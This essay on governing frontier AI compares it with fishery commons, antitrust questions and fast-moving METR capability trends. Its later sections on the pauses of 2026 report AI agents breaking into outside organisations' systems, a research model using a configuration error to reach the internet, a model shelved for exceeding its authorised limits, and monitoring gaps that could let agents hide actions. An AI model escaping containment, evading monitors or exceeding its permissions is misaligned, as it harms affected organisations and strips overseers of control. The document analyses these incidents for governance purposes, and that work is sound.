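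The Pacific whiting fishery had a better outcome. The government capped the total catch, and four companies with factory ships raced to take as much of their sector's share as possible. In 1997 they asked the Justice Department whether they could divide that share in advance. The department said it did not intend to challenge the plan. The official cap already limited output, so the agreement would not reduce output further, and slower fishing could waste less of the catch.

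The whiting case suggests a way to combine public authority with self-governance in AI. If Congress limited how fast developers could scale up certain training runs, developers could ask permission to agree on testing and scheduling details within that limit. Elected officials would decide how much risk the public bears, and developers would use their knowledge to decide how to comply. However, a limit on AI progress would be much harder to define than a limit on the weight of fish caught.

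### Requests for an exemption

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of competition law. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

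By mid-November no American authority had publicly offered an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that asking for both regulation and an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Its likely model, a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, reassures companies that share technical warnings but doesn't address agreements about the pace of development or release dates.

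Most specialists seem to want something similar. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of unnamed experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance or prompt answers for companies that ask about a specific plan. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel, so the panel's views may not represent those of the profession.

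A law requiring developers to slow down would largely avoid the problem, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. Amodei has moved in this direction with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlines legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Such a law would give the final decision to elected officials, who answer to at least some of the people at risk. But Congress would have to pass it under a president who opposes a general slowdown.

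In Ostrom's terms, American developers have a right to organise for testing and sharing warnings, but probably not for limiting output. This distinction is reasonable as long as outsiders bear most of the harm and have no part in the agreement.

### The power to shape other people's rules

Even if governments make the final decision, companies can influence it. Tiffany Morrison and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Black Box of Power in Polycentric Environmental Governance* that writers on polycentric systems have paid too little attention to who has power in them. A diagram with ten centres of decision may hide the fact that one participant influences them all. They distinguish three types of power:

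- Power by design is formal authority, such as a regulator's legal right to fine a company.
- Pragmatic power is the discretion people have when they carry out rules in practice.
- Framing power is the ability to shape how others see a problem and which solutions they consider.

Governments hold most of the formal authority over AI, but developers decide which tests to run and which records to keep, and regulators often rely on the results. Developers also influence what officials worry about. People debating how fast to build frontier models already assume that companies will build them, and caution looks like defeat when the debate is about beating China.

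Money adds to this influence. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that favours stronger rules. Developers also supply the governments that oversee them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1, and the Defense Department awarded four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. An agency that depends on a company's models has a reason to avoid measures that would interrupt its access to them.

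Defenders of polycentric governance reply that many centres are harder to capture than one. Companies that persuade the US federal government to leave them alone still have to deal with the EU, California and the courts, and companies disagree with each other about what to ask for. Whether the reply works depends on whether a company needs to win over every regulator or only one. Suppose it has an independent 30% chance of winning over each of three regulators. If each regulator can block a dangerous release alone, the company has less than a 3% chance of winning over all three. If the company can move its work to any regulator that is lenient, its chance of finding one is about 66%.

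The reply is therefore stronger for access to large markets than for training and internal use, which a company can do wherever the rules are mildest. Framing power weakens it further, because one developer's account of the risks can influence every centre at once. Governments could become more independent by paying for their own testers and giving groups outside the industry the money and access to check developers' claims.

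## Rates of change: rules for a resource that does not hold still

A government that pays for its own testers also has to keep them up to date, because newer models will soon follow the ones they learn to test. Törbel's villagers had an easier job. Their 1517 rule could still work in the 1970s partly because cows still ate hay in winter and grass in summer.

Dietz and colleagues list moderate change as one of five conditions that make a shared resource easier to govern. Users mostly learn how a resource behaves by trial and error. They set a limit, watch what happens for a few seasons and correct it. This fails if conditions change faster than people can read the results, because they are then correcting for a situation that no longer exists.

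New technology can also make an old rule ineffective. A limit on the number of boats may protect a fishery while the boats are small, but if every owner buys an engine and sonar, the fish disappear even though nobody breaks the rule. Dietz and colleagues compare governance to a "coevolutionary race", in which technology increases the damage people can do while people find ways around the rules.

### Cod and the factory trawler

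Industrial fishing is their clearest case of fast change. They cite an estimate that large predatory fish typically declined by 80% within 15 years of the arrival of industrial fishing. Other scientists later argued that the estimate exaggerated the decline for tuna, but few doubt that the new fleets developed faster than the rules for governing them.

People had caught northern cod off Newfoundland for centuries, mostly with hooks, nets and small boats. Factory trawlers, which freeze their catch on board, arrived in the 1950s. The yearly catch rose from under 300,000 tonnes to about 800,000 in 1968, then fell by more than three-quarters in ten years. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, and its scientists came to believe the cod were recovering. The government set generous catch limits, issued more licences and subsidised new vessels.

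The scientists had relied on catches from the offshore fleet. Trawlers with good sonar kept finding the remaining shoals, so their catches held up while inshore fishers, whom the scientists ignored, brought in ever smaller fish. Canada stopped the fishery in 1992, although Dietz and colleagues give the year as 2002. They present the collapse mainly as a failure of information. Better technology contributed to that failure by making large catches a less reliable sign of plentiful fish. When Canada reopened a commercial fishery in 2024, it allowed only 18,000 tonnes.

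### How fast the models change

The most widely quoted measure of change in frontier AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time since 2024 of 89 days, or about three months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relies on a report in The Information to say that METR's November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and puts models such as GPT-6 Astra at tasks of about a working week.

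The choice of doubling time matters a great deal to anyone writing rules. Suppose models can do one-day tasks when lawmakers start work on a law, the lawmakers take two years to finish it, and the trend continues.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length | Length of task when the law is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11-fold | About two working weeks |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold | About three months |
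| 3.6 months | 6.7 | About 100-fold | About five months |
| 3 months | 8 | 256-fold | About a year |

METR's measurements also have an upper limit. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. If a model completes nearly every task in a set, the set can't measure the limit of its ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. The November update adds much longer tasks, but timing a skilled person on a month-long task takes a month, and by then there may be a new model to test.

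Epoch's capability index has risen more steadily. The best score went from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year. If METR's task length doubles three times in a year while the index rises 14 points, each doubling corresponds to about five points, so steady growth in the index is consistent with exponential growth in task length. The index had risen more slowly until April 2024. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in METR's time horizon and in a mathematics index, but no clear one in a fourth measure. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models more easily because software can check the answers.

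The pace may be increasing. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8. The figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research.

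### Longer tasks and greater danger

A model that can do tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and a way to check the result. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in that time, not to what an expert who already knows the project could do. A longer horizon also doesn't guarantee success on any one task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but it always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

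Performance drops when the work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 35% of real research tasks of four to eight hours in October, up from 13% in March. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the length of real work AI can do reliably has grown far more slowly than METR's curve predicts. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

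Naam's argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts of what AI will do to office work. It is less reassuring about misuse, because some dangerous work resembles a benchmark. An attacker trying to break into a network knows at once whether an attempt worked, and can let a model fail 50 times if the next attempt succeeds.

Danger also tends to rise in steps. If breaking into a certain network takes a human expert 20 hours, a model that fails halfway gains no access. A model that can finish gets in, but one that could work ten times as long gets no further into that network. Defenders may also be using the same models to repair it. A lawmaker therefore can't infer the size of the danger from the curve, but the curve does show that models are likely to pass several such steps between the first draft of a law and its first use.

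### Five years for a law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added such duties during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

Other parts of the Act will take longer. The duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 after the Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In Illinois, the governor signed the state's frontier law in July 2026, and the outside audits begin in 2028. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would increase 23-fold in those 18 months.

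A law that is slow to pass can still stay current. The EU's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk doesn't specify a technique, so it applies to a 2026 model as well as it did to a 2023 model, whereas a fixed threshold of training compute goes out of date. The same vagueness that helps the duty last also makes it hard to enforce. Regulators can also act quickly once they have their powers, as the EU's AI Office did when it sent its first questions to developers within a month.

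### Rules that expect to be wrong

Dietz and colleagues believe governance can keep up with change if its designers expect to be wrong. They argue that fixed rules tend to fail because they "place too much confidence in the current state of knowledge". A better system guards against unlikely disasters and allows for change, even if it performs a little worse at first.

In 1994 American regulators, scientists and interested groups negotiated a rule on the by-products that form when water companies disinfect drinking water. They did not know enough to settle the matter, so they agreed to adopt an interim rule, collect better data and then reconsider the rule. The equivalent for AI would be a law that set a provisional testing standard, required developers to report the results and fixed a date for rewriting the standard.

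The date would have to be soon. Between yearly reviews, like the one California plans, task length would grow about eightfold if it doubled every four months and about threefold if it doubled every seven. A review triggered each time a trusted measure doubled would keep pace better, as long as someone could still take the measurement.

They also recommend several layers of authority, because a single distant one is slow to notice that its rule has failed. After the Chinese government created the Wolong Nature Reserve, high-quality habitat there disappeared faster. Not all of the variety they recommend would suit AI. Tradable permits, which cap total pollution and let firms buy and sell shares of the cap, have worked best where stocks and flows were predictable. A market in permits to train frontier models would lack that predictability, since nobody can say in advance how much risk one permit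 would carry.

Rules that are easy to revise are also easy to weaken. The EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Both had a serious reason, but both relaxed a duty before it had much effect. It therefore matters who may revise a rule and on what evidence. If a legislature set a minimum that an agency could only tighten, companies could expect the rules to change but could not count on a long delay.

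### The pauses of 2026

Writers on polycentric governance expect many decision-making centres to learn faster than one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had reason to learn quickly because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

| Pause | What preceded it | How long it lasted | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | OpenAI |
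| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | Break-ins at three organisations, which it disclosed on 30 July | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models and most use of them with tools | A research model reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days | OpenAI |

The companies acted within weeks, faster than any legislature has. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety. By OpenAI's own count, the working time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and much of the growth came after the July attack.

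In September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Agents had escaped again, so the summer's repairs were incomplete. But the model did much less harm this time, and OpenAI apparently stopped the work the same day. In July, the company had taken about a week to discover that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.

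During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and the company repaired them. OpenAI then restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It did not announce the restart until 23 October, so a rival that had promised to hold back for as long as OpenAI did would have waited three weeks longer than it needed to.

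METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, and outsiders had no part in deciding whether the fixes were good enough.

The pauses also did not slow the frontier much. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 6% in 11 days. Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's, and the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. OpenAI shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. But by early December, Zvi's *AI #197* was already describing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest frontier model.

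A short pause can be worthwhile if a company uses it to repair something, as OpenAI did, but it gives people outside the company very little extra time to prepare. Each pause began after an escape or a break-in, so none shows whether a company would stop because a measurement had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic has such a line, an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published this view on 5 November, almost four months later, so about one doubling had passed before the public learned that the models might have crossed it.

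Even close observers underestimated the pace of change. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In September, Anthropic put the factor at at least 1.5. Six weeks later, METR estimated it at close to 2.

### Which lessons travel

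Many centres learn faster than one only if each hears about the others' mistakes. News of software flaws spreads well. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a weakness in Brotli, a free data-compression program that many web servers use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them, which made everyone who installed it safer. OpenAI benefited too, because it uses such software itself.

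Warnings to victims have also become more common. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins, the earliest in April, during the wave of admissions that followed Hugging Face's report.

Companies share much less about why their models are improving. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes could give rivals a roadmap and so increase the danger METR was worried about (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly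 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said the material was commercially sensitive.

McCandlish points out that the knowledge that would help outsiders judge how fast AI is advancing overlaps with the knowledge of how to advance it. Fishers face a similar problem, since a skipper who warns the others that the last big shoal has moved into a certain bay also tells them where to fish. A government institute bound to secrecy could read evidence of AI progress without passing it on to rivals, which is better than either publishing everything or trusting the company.

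Companies can also publish a measure of their progress without revealing what caused it. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November for how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI suggested using it to help pace frontier development. If every developer reported perplexity in the same way, each could see whether the others were speeding up. Developers would first have to agree on which text to test their models on, and the results would not show whether a model stays inside its test environment.

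### The price of a lesson

Sharing lessons matters more when a mistake could be irreversible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company must go through ten serious incidents before its controls work well, and that each incident has a 2% chance of becoming an irreversible disaster. The company then has about an 18% chance of causing a disaster while it learns. If five companies each learn separately, they go through 50 incidents, and the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 64%. If every lesson reaches all five at once, the industry needs only ten incidents in total, and the chance falls back to about 18%.

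Even that would be extremely harmful, and the calculation assumes that lessons stay valid. A control that works on one generation of models may fail on the next, in which case the companies never finish learning. Fast change therefore makes trial and error more dangerous as well as less efficient. A few decades of wrong estimates were enough to destroy most of the cod stock, and Canada could at least close the fishery and wait for the fish to recover.

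Companies can learn from errors with less harm by provoking them deliberately. In September, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences while it monitored them, and it fixed the flaws they found before restarting training. Regulators could require such an exercise before each large training run instead of after an escape. The exercise would still carry risk. In OpenAI's case, some of the flaws let the agents escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet.
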